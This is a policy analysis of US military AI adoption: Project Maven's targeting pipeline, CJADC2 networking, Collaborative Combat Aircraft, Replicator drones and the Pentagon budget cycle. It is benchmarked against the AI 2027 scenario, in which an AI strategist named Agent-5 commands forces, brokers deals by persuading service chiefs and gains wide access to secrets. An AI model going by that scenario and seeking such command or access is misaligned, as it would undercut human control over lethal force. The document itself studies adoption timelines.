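2. Algorithms mark possible targets in the images. An operator clicks on one to turn it into an entry in a shared workflow.
3. Staff confirm what and where the target is, discard any that they may not lawfully strike, and rank the rest.
4. The software proposes aircraft, guns or missiles for the job, and an operator chooses among them.
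5. The request goes up the chain of command, and a commander approves or rejects it.
6. A unit fires, and analysts record the damage in the same system.

The large language models added later speed up the work around the decision, Manson says in the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). They don't find objects in the images. Manson puts the number of data feeds at 179.

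People still decide whether to strike, but they do less of the work leading up to that decision. In 2023 and 2024 Manson found that people took part at six points in the military's own decision cycle. With Maven, computers were replacing people at three of those points, and a person was becoming a supervisor at one. Pentagon policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which doesn't require a person at every step.

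A former senior defence official distinguished two kinds of system in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). One produces targets and hands them to humans for review, and the other directs strikes from the platform itself. The official thought Maven could move from the first to the second. That change would begin to give Maven operational authority, in the sense used earlier.

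### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The best-documented results come from the 18th Airborne Corps, an Army formation that deploys at short notice to crises abroad. In 2020 it began a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon to test whether Maven Smart System could help artillery and aircraft hit targets. The exercises started with basic simulations and progressed to live fire at practice targets. Developers changed the software in 90-day cycles timed to the exercises. At least 21 companies took part, and managers sometimes gave several of them the same task to compare their approaches. The companies' engineers sat beside the soldiers to teach them the system and collect complaints.

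Probasco reports that the Corps matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war, which many regard as the most efficient in American military history. The Corps had about 20 people in its cell, compared with more than 2,000 in the Iraq cell.

That is a huge saving, even allowing for problems with the comparison. The Corps was shooting at practice targets, with no enemy trying to kill its staff or jam its networks. The figure of 20 also seems to leave out the engineers. Because the system is still in use, Probasco withholds operational details, so her comparison doesn't include how many targets each cell handled or how often it was right.

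Army leaders want firing units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. If the same 20 people made them all without checking each other's work, each would have to make one every 72 seconds. Probasco doesn't say that the Corps has reached this goal.

Only one measure of Maven's accuracy from the Corps is public. In 2024, according to Kane and Chaudhry, Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts in the same evaluations. But soldiers had learned from the exercises when to distrust it. They noticed when changing weather made an algorithm perform worse, and sometimes switched algorithms off.

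The Corps had been practising for about two years when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The Corps then sent people to Europe to help run a targeting cell. The algorithms couldn't handle snow or tanks, so the staff gathered new images and had technology companies retrain the software overnight. By May the Corps was often passing Ukraine what it called "points of interest", a name that avoided implying that the United States was choosing targets. It sent 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest.

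### Contracts, users and a permanent budget

Maven's place in the Pentagon took longer to settle. Around 2022 the department began dividing the project among three offices, and in October 2022 an official blamed Congress for delaying the transfer, as Demarest (2022) reported in *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*. In 2023 part of Maven moved to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, and became a program of record, which gave it its own approved place in the multi-year budget. The Army's version of Maven Smart System still had no such place in the budget.

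In May 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a five-year contract worth $480 million. Albon's *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (2024) reported that the contract would bring the software to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations around the world. A year later the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. NATO bought its own version in spring 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that every combatant command was using the system by March 2026.

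On 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven Smart System a Pentagon-wide program of record by the end of September. Their almost two dozen tasks included moving its management from the geospatial agency to CDAO and its contracts to an Army agreement. Eight days before the deadline, Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, still described this as an instruction, which leaves the completion date uncertain.

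Probasco told DefenseScoop that the services don't really start work on doctrine, training and maintenance until they see that a system is a program of record. That is why Maven had no formal training even though it was in daily use. But she also thinks Maven would have grown more slowly with that status, because it succeeded by having so little structure.

About 50,000 people used Maven in January 2026, and the war with Iran helped push the number past 100,000 by September. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes Stanley as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. These replacements are better evidence of reliance than the user count, because staff can't easily return to a tool their headquarters has retired.

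The Marine Corps is further behind in adopting Maven than the total suggests. Until October 2026, its licence covered only certain units, and only on the secret network. Every command can now have accounts, but only about 5,500 Marines, a small minority of the service, had used the system in the month before an August training summit. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, reports that the implementation plan is still to come. Marines do now file situation reports through a Maven application instead of by hand.

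### The campaign against Iran

Central Command struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign, which the Pentagon called Operation Epic Fury. According to Kane and Chaudhry, that was more than double the tempo of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Officials say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours. Manson recalls that the total was about 6,000 after ten days. It was 13,000 after 38 days.

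These figures are good evidence that American forces could strike quickly for weeks, but weaker evidence of how much AI contributed. Planners may have chosen many of the first day's targets long before the war, and Manson points out that the pace "doesn't have to be because of AI". It also depends on the number of aircraft and missiles in range. Central Command's commander gave stronger evidence of AI's contribution when he said it had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds.

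GZERO Media (2026) describes the 5,000 targets a day credited to Claude as a processing capacity, not a count of strikes. The campaign averaged about 340 strikes a day. At 5,000 a day, the military would have processed all 13,000 in under three days, so target processing probably did not limit the campaign. Weapons, aircraft, approvals and the supply of worthwhile targets are more likely limits. Stanley asked whether American supply chains could support that kind of fighting for months or years.

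The totals don't show how many strikes hit what the planners thought they were hitting. Kane and Chaudhry find that nobody can say how many of Maven's identifications in the campaign were correct, because there has been so little independent testing. The 2024 accuracy figure doesn't provide either number, since the software may have improved since then and a wrong label leads to a wrong strike only if the people checking it miss the mistake.

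The worst known error was an American strike on an Iranian school, which killed 156 people, 120 of them children. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the evidence so far points to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases, not to a specific AI error. Disconnected databases would still reflect poorly on Maven, whose purpose is to bring the military's data together.

In April, after more than 12,000 targets had been struck, Manson told Hendrix that the United States had not achieved its aims in Iran. A faster targeting system can't fix a war plan if destroying the targets doesn't produce the result the government wants.

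### Which delays would a better AI have avoided?

Maven's first few years were slow largely because the technology was bad. The labels flickered, the detections were often wrong, and Manson says the product stayed "extremely shonky for years" after Somalia. A superhuman AI would presumably recognise objects reliably, including a tank in the snow, so Maven's early delays are a poor guide to how long an army would take to adopt one.

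The organisational delays are more relevant, because old computers and security checks would obstruct even an excellent algorithm. Maven went to Somalia partly because the armed services were resisting it and someone on the team knew a commander there. Horowitz had expected Maven to meet little resistance, but resistance grew when Cukor turned the project from labelling video towards artillery. The intelligence community had other plans for that money. Maven then faced a hold-up in Congress, division among three offices, and a wait for formal training.

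Some delays came from both the technology and the military's need to adapt to it. Soldiers doubted Maven's software because it didn't work, and many changed their minds once it did, so a better model would have won them over sooner. Maven's exercises improved the algorithms, but they also taught officers how to run a targeting cell with far fewer people, and a force would need some of that practice with any AI.

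Roughly, immature technology explains much of the four and a half years between Maven's first use in the field and its regular use for Ukraine, and organisation explains more of the four years from then until Feinberg's order. A superhuman AI delivered in 2017 might therefore have needed about four years, not nine, to get as far as Maven has. One delivered today could move faster in targeting by working through Maven, as Claude did, but it would have less of a head start in jobs that Maven doesn't do. The doubling of users during 2026 suggests that a war speeds up access a good deal.

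| Stage | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Access | December 2017 | First algorithms in the field |
| Operational use | By May 2022 | The 18th Airborne Corps regularly sends Maven-assisted target locations to Ukraine |
| Institutional footing | Partial | Program of record for one part in 2023; order covering Maven Smart System in March 2026; training and doctrine still incomplete |
| Force-wide integration | Not reached | In every combatant command by March 2026, but few Marines use it |

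By 2022 the Corps had built a targeting cell around Maven. Operational use could be dated earlier, to 2018 or 2019, when Maven was running in Afghanistan, but many of its users there could ignore it and work as before.

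## Joint all-domain command and control

Maven can show a commander only the data that reaches it, and many of the armed forces' sensors and weapons still can't exchange data. The Pentagon's plan for connecting them is Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), of which Maven is now a main component. The original aim was to let any sensor in any service pass data to any commander or weapon, on land, at sea, in the air, in space or on computer networks. In 2023 the Pentagon added allies to the plan and renamed it Combined JADC2, or CJADC2.

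In AI 2027, Agent-5 could command forces only if much of this work were already done, because an AI strategist can't direct units that aren't connected to its network.

### From an Air Force radar to an Army launcher

Suppose an Air Force surveillance aircraft spots a moving enemy missile launcher, and the nearest weapon that can hit it is an Army rocket battery. The aircraft has to report the target's position, the time and the margin of error in a format that the Army's fire-control software can read. If the software drops the time, the rockets may land where the launcher was ten minutes earlier. The report also has to travel over radios that both services can use, or through a relay that converts between their signals, possibly while the enemy is jamming them.

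The battery may not be able to act on a message even if it arrives intact. If the Air Force classifies the radar data above the battery's clearance, somebody has to remove the sensitive parts and approve the release. Even with a perfect data link, the Army commander who gives the battery its orders must still accept the target as genuine and lawful and make sure that no friendly aircraft are in the rockets' path before authorizing fire.

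People currently bridge many of these gaps by hand. *Defense Command and Control* (2025), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes analysts who read data from several displays and retype it into another system. This "swivel chair" method is adequate for targeting a building but slow for targeting a vehicle, which can drive away.

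### Separate projects, 2019 to 2024

The Pentagon set out its goals for JADC2 in 2019 and in January 2020 created a team to coordinate the work. The team could recommend how to spend money, but each service ran its own project. The Air Force had the Advanced Battle Management System, the Army had Project Convergence and the Navy had Project Overmatch. In July 2021 the team compared its strategy with existing requirements for command and control. In March 2022 the Pentagon published a summary of the strategy and signed an implementation plan.

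Progress on the equipment was slower. Defense One's *Air Force 'Needs to Do More' to Address JADC2 Concerns, GAO Says* (2023) reported that the Air Force had not yet delivered any capabilities. Two years later the Air Force asked for more than $1 billion for its project, nearly twice its previous request. Luke Cropsey, the general in charge, admitted to a record of "too much talk and not enough action", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force's Big IT Programs Need 'Course Correction,' General Says*.

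On 21 February 2024, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced that a "minimum viable capability" for CJADC2 was "real and ready now", but she wouldn't say where it was or what it was for (Demarest 2024, *Pentagon achieves ‘minimum viable’ version of CJADC2, Hicks says*). The capability came out of the Global Information Dominance Experiments, a series of tests that CDAO had revived in 2023 and ran about every three months. Hicks added that delivering software "doesn't take years or decades". That was a fair description of the experiments, but the Pentagon had been working on JADC2 for about five years.

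Because the details are secret, the announcement is decent evidence that some forces had a working connection, but it doesn't show how many. In July 2025, the DoD Inspector General (2025) reported that an Air Force design for linking American commands to allies' networks had no clearly defined standards for a minimum viable release. That design is only one part of CJADC2, so the finding doesn't contradict Hicks, but it suggests that an office could define "minimum viable" however it wanted.

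### What GAO found

In its April 2025 review, still its newest on the effort as a whole, GAO's main criticism was that nobody could tell whether the spending was producing progress. The Pentagon had requested more than $1.4 billion for CJADC2 in fiscal 2025 but had no framework for guiding those investments or measuring progress toward its goals. Eight of the eleven combatant commands had large data-sharing projects of their own, and officials at several commands couldn't explain how their work contributed to CJADC2. Air Force officials and some commands told GAO that the coordinating team's documents hadn't changed how they thought about command and control.

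The goal had also changed. A senior Air Force official said that people now largely saw connecting every sensor to every shooter as unrealistic and unhelpful. In October 2024 the team replaced that slogan with a list of twelve functions, including tracking targets over time, generating courses of action and selecting the best, and managing rules of engagement. This aim is more sensible, and the functions closely resemble the work an AI strategist would do.

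Some of the experiments had worked well. Central Command said it could identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours after adopting data-sharing methods from one of them. Its planners could also see at once whether supplies would support a proposed operation, a check that had previously required combining documents and slide decks from two sets of staff. But the Pentagon wasn't sharing these lessons widely, and the leaders of CJADC2 told GAO that problems such as excessive secrecy were outside their remit. The Pentagon fully accepted two of GAO's three recommendations. It only partly accepted the third, which was to build the missing framework, saying that an existing management process would serve that purpose once it matured.

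### The state of the effort in late 2026

DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027 to move beyond ‘fragmented’* (2026) reports that the Pentagon requested over $2 billion for joint command-and-control software and support, up from about $240 million the year before. More than $1.5 billion of that would widen access to Maven, which Croxton says now also handles data on logistics, readiness and budgets. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *C3BM takes lead on Joint Fires Network* (2026) reports that the Joint Fires Network, a prototype that helps Indo-Pacific Command plan strikes across the services, got its own programme office in October 2025. Officials also proposed an office to merge Maven with another CDAO data system, but DefenseScoop (2026) could not get a clear answer about its status in August.

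The best public evidence from the field concerns the Army's new network, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2). In July 2026 the 4th Infantry Division tested it in a ten-day exercise in the Mojave Desert with about 10,000 soldiers. According to DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026), troops found live location tracking and some AI-backed applications useful. But hardware overheated, and a few soldiers cooled their antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. Connections also failed fairly often, and some applications lacked data that soldiers needed.

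Military Times (2026) reported that the division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, called the system "functional but not optimized" and said his unit would spend the next year refining how it fights with the system. The division had already been testing the network for nearly a year. Officials expect later units to adopt it faster, which seems likely because the first division has found many of the faults.

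In August, GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) reviewed only NGC2 and found gaps like those in the wider effort. The Army tentatively aims to equip 11 divisions and four corps with NGC2 by the end of fiscal 2032, but it had no schedule for which units would get the network after fiscal 2027 and no estimate of its full lifetime cost. Equipping the 4th Infantry Division alone cost more than $1 billion.

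The goal is barely credible on paper. If current plans hold, four of the fifteen formations will have at least part of the network by the end of fiscal 2027. Army officials' cost figures assume two more formations a year, which would bring the total to fourteen by the deadline, with no allowance for a bad year or a budget cut.

### Could AI connect the forces itself?

The best reason to think the old timetable won't apply is that capable AI could write the translation software and clean the data. The Army's experience supports this. Joe Welch, who manages the purchase of its command-and-control systems, told DefenseScoop that data and applications for higher headquarters are more straightforward to provide than radios and computers for lower units. In a May 2026 exercise, another division working from Hawaii, the continental United States and the Philippines used one data platform to combine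 sensors, weapons and airspace control, according to DVIDS (2026), the Pentagon's media service.

A superhuman AI might not need proper interfaces between systems. Thousands of copies could transfer the data themselves by reading every display and typing into every system, much faster than analysts can. That would avoid years of argument about data standards, at least in headquarters where the screens are already in one room.

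The Army requested $3.3 billion for NGC2 in fiscal 2026, of which $355 million, or about 11 percent, was for applications and data. The rest was for computing infrastructure and for the radios and satellite links that carry the data. Even free and perfect software would have saved the Army only about a tenth of that amount. Budget shares don't translate directly into time, however, and the infrastructure includes some cloud computing.

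The table sorts the main obstacles that GAO identified and the Army found in its tests. The last column is an assessment of what very capable AI could do about each.

| Obstacle | Type | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Incompatible data formats | Code | Write most of the translation software in days or weeks, leaving the tests |
| Interfaces that a contractor owns | Code and contracts | Build a workaround, though the contractor may hold the legal rights |
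| Unsuitable radios, overheating and weak links | Hardware | Design better equipment, which factories must make and units must install |
| Data that is too secret to share | Security rules | Sort and redact it quickly, if officials grant access and the power to release it |
| Services that fund their own projects first | Rivalry | Propose compromises, which leaders must impose |
| Allies without data-sharing agreements | Diplomacy | Draft agreements, which governments must sign |

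Even the code needs more careful testing than an office chatbot does, because an error in translating messages between the radar and the rocket battery could kill American soldiers. AI could run millions of simulated messages through the software, but the Army would still want to test it with real equipment in bad weather and under jamming.

Security rules are harder to judge because a president could change many of them in a day. The military departments can classify data but cannot authorise its transfer between classification levels, and officials blame this for some of the longest delays. A panicked government might give its AI access to everything, but an AI that could see every secret would be a very valuable target for spies. The separate clusters for classified material in AI 2027 would reduce that risk, but they could also keep apart the information that a strategist most needs to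 combine.

Rivalry would ease under pressure from the top, but not necessarily with better technology. GAO has found that services short of money tend to favour their own capabilities over joint ones, and that intelligence agencies often withhold data from the wider Pentagon. The scenario's reliance on persuasion makes more sense here than for training or hardware. An AI that advised every service chief and had information on what each one wanted might broker a deal that a committee had failed to reach since 2020.

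### What an AI strategist could reach

Planning a campaign from headquarters would require the least new work. Every combatant command already uses Maven, and the Pentagon's Agent Network project aims to embed AI agents in systems like it, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). Agent-5 could study the available data and choose a plan, and staff officers could pass its orders down through the usual channels. The joint command network would not prevent this by mid-2028, the date in AI 2027.

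Directing individual units from moment to moment is much more demanding because it requires reliable links down to the launcher. The Army doesn't expect to finish those links before 2032, and an enemy would attack them. In a test early in 2026, Army evaluators judged NGC2's communications resilient but had not stressed them to their full capacity. The Pentagon's fiscal 2027 request includes $60 million for a virtual command centre for troops with poor connections, compared with the $1.5 billion for Maven. Under present plans, an AI would have access to extensive information at headquarters but far less control over units at the front.

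Connecting the forces that matter most could change a war years before the whole network was complete. A war over Taiwan, for example, might depend on a few submarines, bomber squadrons and missile batteries, and the Army plans to equip its Pacific-focused I Corps first among the new units. A newly built robot army, as in the slowdown ending, could also use common data formats and radios from the start.

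The dates below are for CJADC2 as a joint effort, since the progress of one service doesn't connect it to the others.

| Stage | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Access | February 2024 | Hicks announces a minimum viable capability at an undisclosed location |
| Operational use | By April 2025, in part | Central Command credits shared data with a tenfold rise in the targets it can handle |
| Institutional footing | Partial | Maven becomes a program of record in March 2026 and larger budgets are planned to 2031, but the 4th Infantry Division is still working out how to fight with NGC2 |
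| Force-wide integration | Not reached | The Army's tentative goal for its own divisions and corps is the end of fiscal 2032 |

If the Army meets that goal, thirteen years will have passed since the Pentagon first set out its plans, only slightly less than the US Navy needed for carriers. The Air Force and Navy would still have to connect their forces to the Army's.

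## Collaborative Combat Aircraft and the Replicator drone programme

Maven and the joint networks consist mostly of software and communications equipment. Autonomous weapons also need airframes, engines and explosives, so they are a better test of *AI 2027*'s claim that new drones and missiles would appear within months of superintelligence. The Pentagon has recently made two serious attempts to field such weapons quickly. The Air Force is developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed fighters. Replicator, which ran from 2023 to 2025, tried to field thousands of cheaper drones in two years.

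Both attempts have been fast by the Pentagon's standards. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that major programmes take over 12 years on average to deliver a capability, and GAO expects that average to rise. The Pentagon also has an accelerated route that should take five years, but 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 started with technologies that weren't ready.

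### Collaborative Combat Aircraft, 2024 to 2026

In January 2024 the Air Force gave five companies initial contracts for CCA, and in April it chose two of them, Anduril and General Atomics, to build test aircraft. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2024), the Air Force planned at that time to decide on production in fiscal 2026 and to have a fully operational capability before the end of the decade.

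The Air Force has kept to that plan so far. General Atomics first flew its YFQ-42A in August 2025. Chomsky's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft* reports that the company counts 15 months from contract to first flight. Anduril's YFQ-44A followed about two months later. In February 2026 the Air Force validated a common software design that lets either aircraft run any supplier's autonomy software. It was also testing how the aircraft carry weapons. In April its Experimental Operations Unit flew several sorties in California to practise operating and supplying the jets in places an enemy might attack, according to Shephard Media's *Industry makes strides on CCA programme*.

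On 17 June 2026 the Air Force awarded production contracts to both companies, four months ahead of schedule. It expects to buy more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and eventually to field about 1,000, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the first jet from Anduril's Ohio factory had left the production line by the end of July. In early December, *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* (Singsit, 2026) described a test in which General Atomics' aircraft launched an air-to-air missile.

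The programme therefore took about 27 months to go from choosing builders to having an aircraft come off a production line. That slightly understates the development time, because Anduril didn't start its design from scratch. It had bought the company behind the design in September 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The Air Force hasn't disclosed what the contracts are worth. Shephard Media's *June drone digest* estimates $4.5 billion for the first 150 aircraft, or $30 million each, based on the programme's early target price. The Air Force has asked for $996.5 million to buy CCA in fiscal 2027, plus $150 million towards the following year's aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants Nearly $1 Billion to Start Buying CCAs in 2027*. At $30 million each, $996.5 million would buy about 33 jets, which is the yearly rate needed to reach 150 by the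 end of 2030.

That rate is already too low, because in September the Air Force raised its goal to at least 500 aircraft by 2032 (Trevithick, 2026, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*). To meet it, the companies would have to average nearly 80 a year from the June contracts until the end of 2032. General Atomics has since brought in a Boeing subsidiary, Spirit Defense, to help it build more (Trevithick, 2026, *General Atomics FQ-42 CCA Drone Production Ramp Up To Be Boosted*).

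### What takes the time

The last column of this table is an assessment of how much a superhuman AI designer could help with each step.

| Step | Progress by December 2026 | What superhuman design help could change |
|---|---|---|
| Airframe | Flew about 16 months after the Air Force chose the builders | Cut the design work to weeks, though somebody still has to build the prototypes |
| Autonomy software | Three companies are competing; main supplier due by summer 2027 | Write most of it quickly and test it in simulation |
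| Flight-safety evidence | Weapons tests under way since at least February | Pick the most informative flights, which the aircraft must then make |
| Pilots' tactics | Experimental unit at work | Suggest tactics and run better simulators; pilots still need practice |
| Basing | Air Force named Beale Air Force Base, California, as its preferred site in May 2025 | Plan the work, but not pour the concrete |
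| Maintenance | First supply exercise in April | Predict which parts will fail; mechanics and spares have to be in place |
| Production | First factory-built jet in July | Simplify the design and the production line; factories still need tools, parts and workers |

A superhuman AI could help soonest with software. The Air Force buys the autonomy software separately from the aircraft and can license it from any of six companies over the next six years, so it could install a much better AI pilot in existing jets. But if such software arrived at the end of 2027, the Air Force might have only a few dozen jets that could use it.

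Flight-safety evidence is harder to speed up. Ten test aircraft each flying two hours a day would log 1,000 hours in 50 days. Even if nothing dangerous happened in that time, testers could be 95 percent confident only that dangerous failures occur less than about once every 330 hours. A pilot who has to fly close to one of these jets might reasonably want a lower proven failure rate. A major software change could also restart the count, so an AI that kept improving the software might make the evidence harder to collect. Simulated hours could replace some of these flights but not all of them.

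### What Replicator delivered

Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, announced Replicator on 28 August 2023. She promised to field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, in domains such as air and sea. They would be attritable, meaning cheap enough that commanders could accept losing them. Replicator was meant to offset China's larger numbers of ships and missiles. It cost about $1 billion over two years.

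*Move Fast and Scale* (Hicks and Sherman, 2026) is an insiders' account of what followed. Officials normally take one to two years to agree on what commanders need and choose systems to meet those needs. For Replicator they did this in under four months, largely by working on several steps at once. For example, when three offices had to confirm a requirement, they joined one secure call instead of sending a memo from one office to the next. The first deliveries came in spring 2024, about nine months after the announcement. Hicks and Sherman are defending their own project, but these dates are specific and impressive.

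Replicator's systems included scout drones, uncrewed boats, an undersea vehicle and the Switchblade 600, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it.

By the deadline in August 2025, Replicator had apparently delivered hundreds of systems, not thousands. The exact number is classified, according to The Washington Times (2025). The best source is T.S. Allen, who ran the effort until early that summer. In the Brookings Institution's recorded discussion *Replicator and Beyond* (2025), Allen said troops had received hundreds of drones by the time he left and thousands more were on contract. The August total may have been somewhat higher. Hicks, who left office in January 2025, believed then that the effort was on track and says she doesn't know whether it later met the goal.

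Funding problems caused some of Replicator's trouble. The programme was supposed to use the ordinary budget process, but Congress passed the fiscal 2024 budget six months late and never passed a regular one for 2025. The Pentagon asked to move $300 million from other programmes to start Replicator, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026).

Industry was also far from ready to produce drones in large numbers. Aditi Kumar, who helped to lead the effort, said at Brookings that she believed even the Switchblade 600 was still being made in single digits when Replicator chose it. Her team deliberately took a risk on new companies, some of which couldn't deliver in two years. That may have been a good investment in future production, but it made the deadline harder to meet.

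Several of the drones also failed repeatedly in tests, according to DroneXL's (2025) summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation. Responsible Statecraft reports that the Journal also found that some systems were too expensive or unfinished, and that the Pentagon lacked software to control drones from different makers together. Replicator had hired seven companies to work on autonomy and control software, so its leaders knew about the problem. Kumar said that thousands of pieces of hardware were "not that helpful" to a commander who had to coordinate them all.

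A superhuman AI could probably have fixed the software and many of the faulty designs. It might also have helped a small company plan a factory, but the company would still have needed to hire workers and buy machines, and Congress would still have decided when to pass the budgets that came late.

Allen's favourite success also shows how much work remains after delivery, none of which Replicator's deadline covered. An Army brigade commander who had taken over a unit with no modern drones received several types through Replicator. A year later he reported that they were among his most lethal weapons in exercises, but his staff then spent about an hour listing what still needed fixing. Allen thought that land forces probably needed ten times what Replicator had delivered. The Congressional Research Service asks how many people it would take to operate thousands of drones, how to train them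 and whether the services would need to reorganise.

### Bigger orders and a new command

In August 2025 the Pentagon moved Replicator's second phase, which bought defences against small drones, to a new task force. A month later the Journal reported that the original drone effort had passed to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, part of Special Operations Command. An official at the unit that had coordinated Replicator called it a "prototype effort" on its way to the military services, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* (2025), although the programme had promised thousands of working weapons.

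Funding grew considerably. Hicks and Sherman estimate that a law passed in July 2025 put $4 billion to $8 billion into expanding the kinds of systems Replicator had bought. In November the Army announced that it wanted at least a million drones over the next two to three years. Even over three years, that would mean about 28,000 a month, whereas Replicator took two years to deliver hundreds. The Army can buy smaller and simpler drones, and Ukraine shows such numbers are possible, but the goal still requires an enormous expansion of American production. Among more expensive drones, the Air Force's September 2026 plans include 500 to replace its MQ-9 Reapers, in addition to the 500 CCA.

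On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star officer (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Each service will also set up its own component (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). The next day the Army ordered the creation of a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command (Scanlon, 2026, *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*).

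Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, obtained the schedule, which two officials issued on 30 November:

- By 4 December 2026, tell the services to create career fields for robotics.
- By 31 December, discuss with Congress the command's powers to buy equipment and to act in some ways like a military service.
- By 7 January 2027, send the President a nominee to lead it.
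- By 1 October 2027, reach initial operational capability, meaning that the command can begin some of its work.

Creating a command of this type requires a law. If Congress doesn't pass one, Hegseth would delegate powers he already has under the memo's fallback plan. The command could probably then open on time, but with less control over money and people than its planners want.

Career fields may matter more than the headquarters. An officer who can be promoted for commanding drones has a reason to specialise in them, though adoption-capacity theory would predict that existing specialities will resist. The memo allows four days for telling the services to create these careers, but filling them with experienced people takes years. If events followed both the memo's schedule and that of *AI 2027*'s race ending, the command would be less than a year old when commanders sped up Agent-5's deployment.

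### How the dates compare with AI 2027

The CCA programme took 27 months to go from choosing builders to a factory-built jet, and it needs about 54 more to reach 150 aircraft if the Air Force meets its goal at the end of 2030. Applying *AI 2027*'s fivefold speed-up for factory conversion to the whole CCA schedule gives roughly five months to the first aircraft and another eleven to the 150th. This estimate is generous because it assumes that flight tests speed up as much as design. The total of sixteen months would fit the race ending, which allows one to two years between superintelligence and the new arsenals, but not the slowdown ending, which allows one month.

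Small drones could come sooner. Replicator got its first ones to troops in nine months because it picked existing designs, and a superintelligence could do the same. The slowdown ending is therefore more believable if its first weapons are improved versions of drones already in production. A month would still be very short for a new kind of missile or jet, and neither American programme suggests that troops would know how to use one by then.

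| Stage | CCA | Replicator and its successors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | By April 2026, when the experimental unit held its exercise | Spring 2024, with the first deliveries |
| Operational use | Not reached; planned before the end of the decade | No clear public evidence; Allen describes use in exercises |
| Institutional footing | Partial: production contracts and a budget request, but tactics are still developing | Partial: much more money, but the Pentagon is still setting up the command and career fields |
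| Force-wide integration | Not reached; the Air Force wants at least 500 by 2032 | Not reached; the Army wants a million drones within two to three years of November 2025 |

If CCA becomes operational on time, it will have taken six or seven years from the first contracts, about half the average GAO reports for a major programme.

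## The Pentagon's budget cycle and acquisition pathways

Replicator's leaders chose their drones quickly, but they still had to ask Congress to let them take money from other programmes. The Pentagon sets its budgets so far ahead that money for a new idea normally arrives about two years after somebody proposes it. To adopt superhuman AI faster than that, officials would have to use money Congress had already approved for something similar, or persuade Congress to act outside the normal budget cycle.

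### From a proposal to an appropriation

The Pentagon has used roughly the same system since 1961. It now goes by the name of planning, programming, budgeting and execution (PPBE). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* puts the usual start of a cycle more than two years before the year in which the Pentagon expects to spend the money. The Commission on PPBE Reform (2024), a bipartisan body that Congress created, describes four phases:

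1. **Planning.** Officials turn the national strategy into guidance that tells the services what to prioritise. The guidance is often late, and the services start work without it.
2. **Programming.** Each service spends at least a year building a five-year spending plan, which it usually submits in the summer. Pentagon analysts review the plans in the autumn and order changes.
3. **Budgeting.** Over the same autumn and winter, officials turn the first year of the plan into a detailed request, which is due in Congress on the first Monday in February. Congress then has about eight months to hold hearings and vote.
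4. **Execution.** The fiscal year begins on 1 October. The Pentagon has one to five years to commit the money, depending on its type.

Budget cycles overlap, so in any December officials are spending one year's money, finishing the request for the next year and drafting plans for the year after that. A new idea normally has to go into the plans they are still drafting, which is why it takes about two years to get funded.

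The commission credits the system with giving everyone a hearing and making leaders consider costs several years ahead. These strengths matter much more for a submarine that will serve for decades than for an AI model that may be out of date before the services submit their plans.

### An AI that appears in December 2027

Suppose superintelligence arrives in December 2027, as in the race ending of *AI 2027*, and the Army wants a new programme to put it in every brigade headquarters. Fiscal 2028 has already begun, and the fiscal 2029 request is nearly finished. The next open budget is therefore fiscal 2030's, which the services are already drafting.

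| Date | Step | Months after the AI appears |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2028 | The Army submits its five-year plan | About 7 |
| Autumn 2028 | The Pentagon and the White House budget office review it | About 10 |
| 5 February 2029 | The President's request is due in Congress | 14 |
| 1 October 2029 | Fiscal 2030 begins | 22 |
| Early February 2030 | Full-year funding arrives, if Congress is as late as it was for fiscal 2026 | 26 |

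The process may take longer than 22 months, because a new presidential term begins on 20 January 2029 and a new administration usually sends its first budget late. In the race ending, commanders speed up Agent-5's deployment in mid-2028, when the Army would just be submitting its plan.

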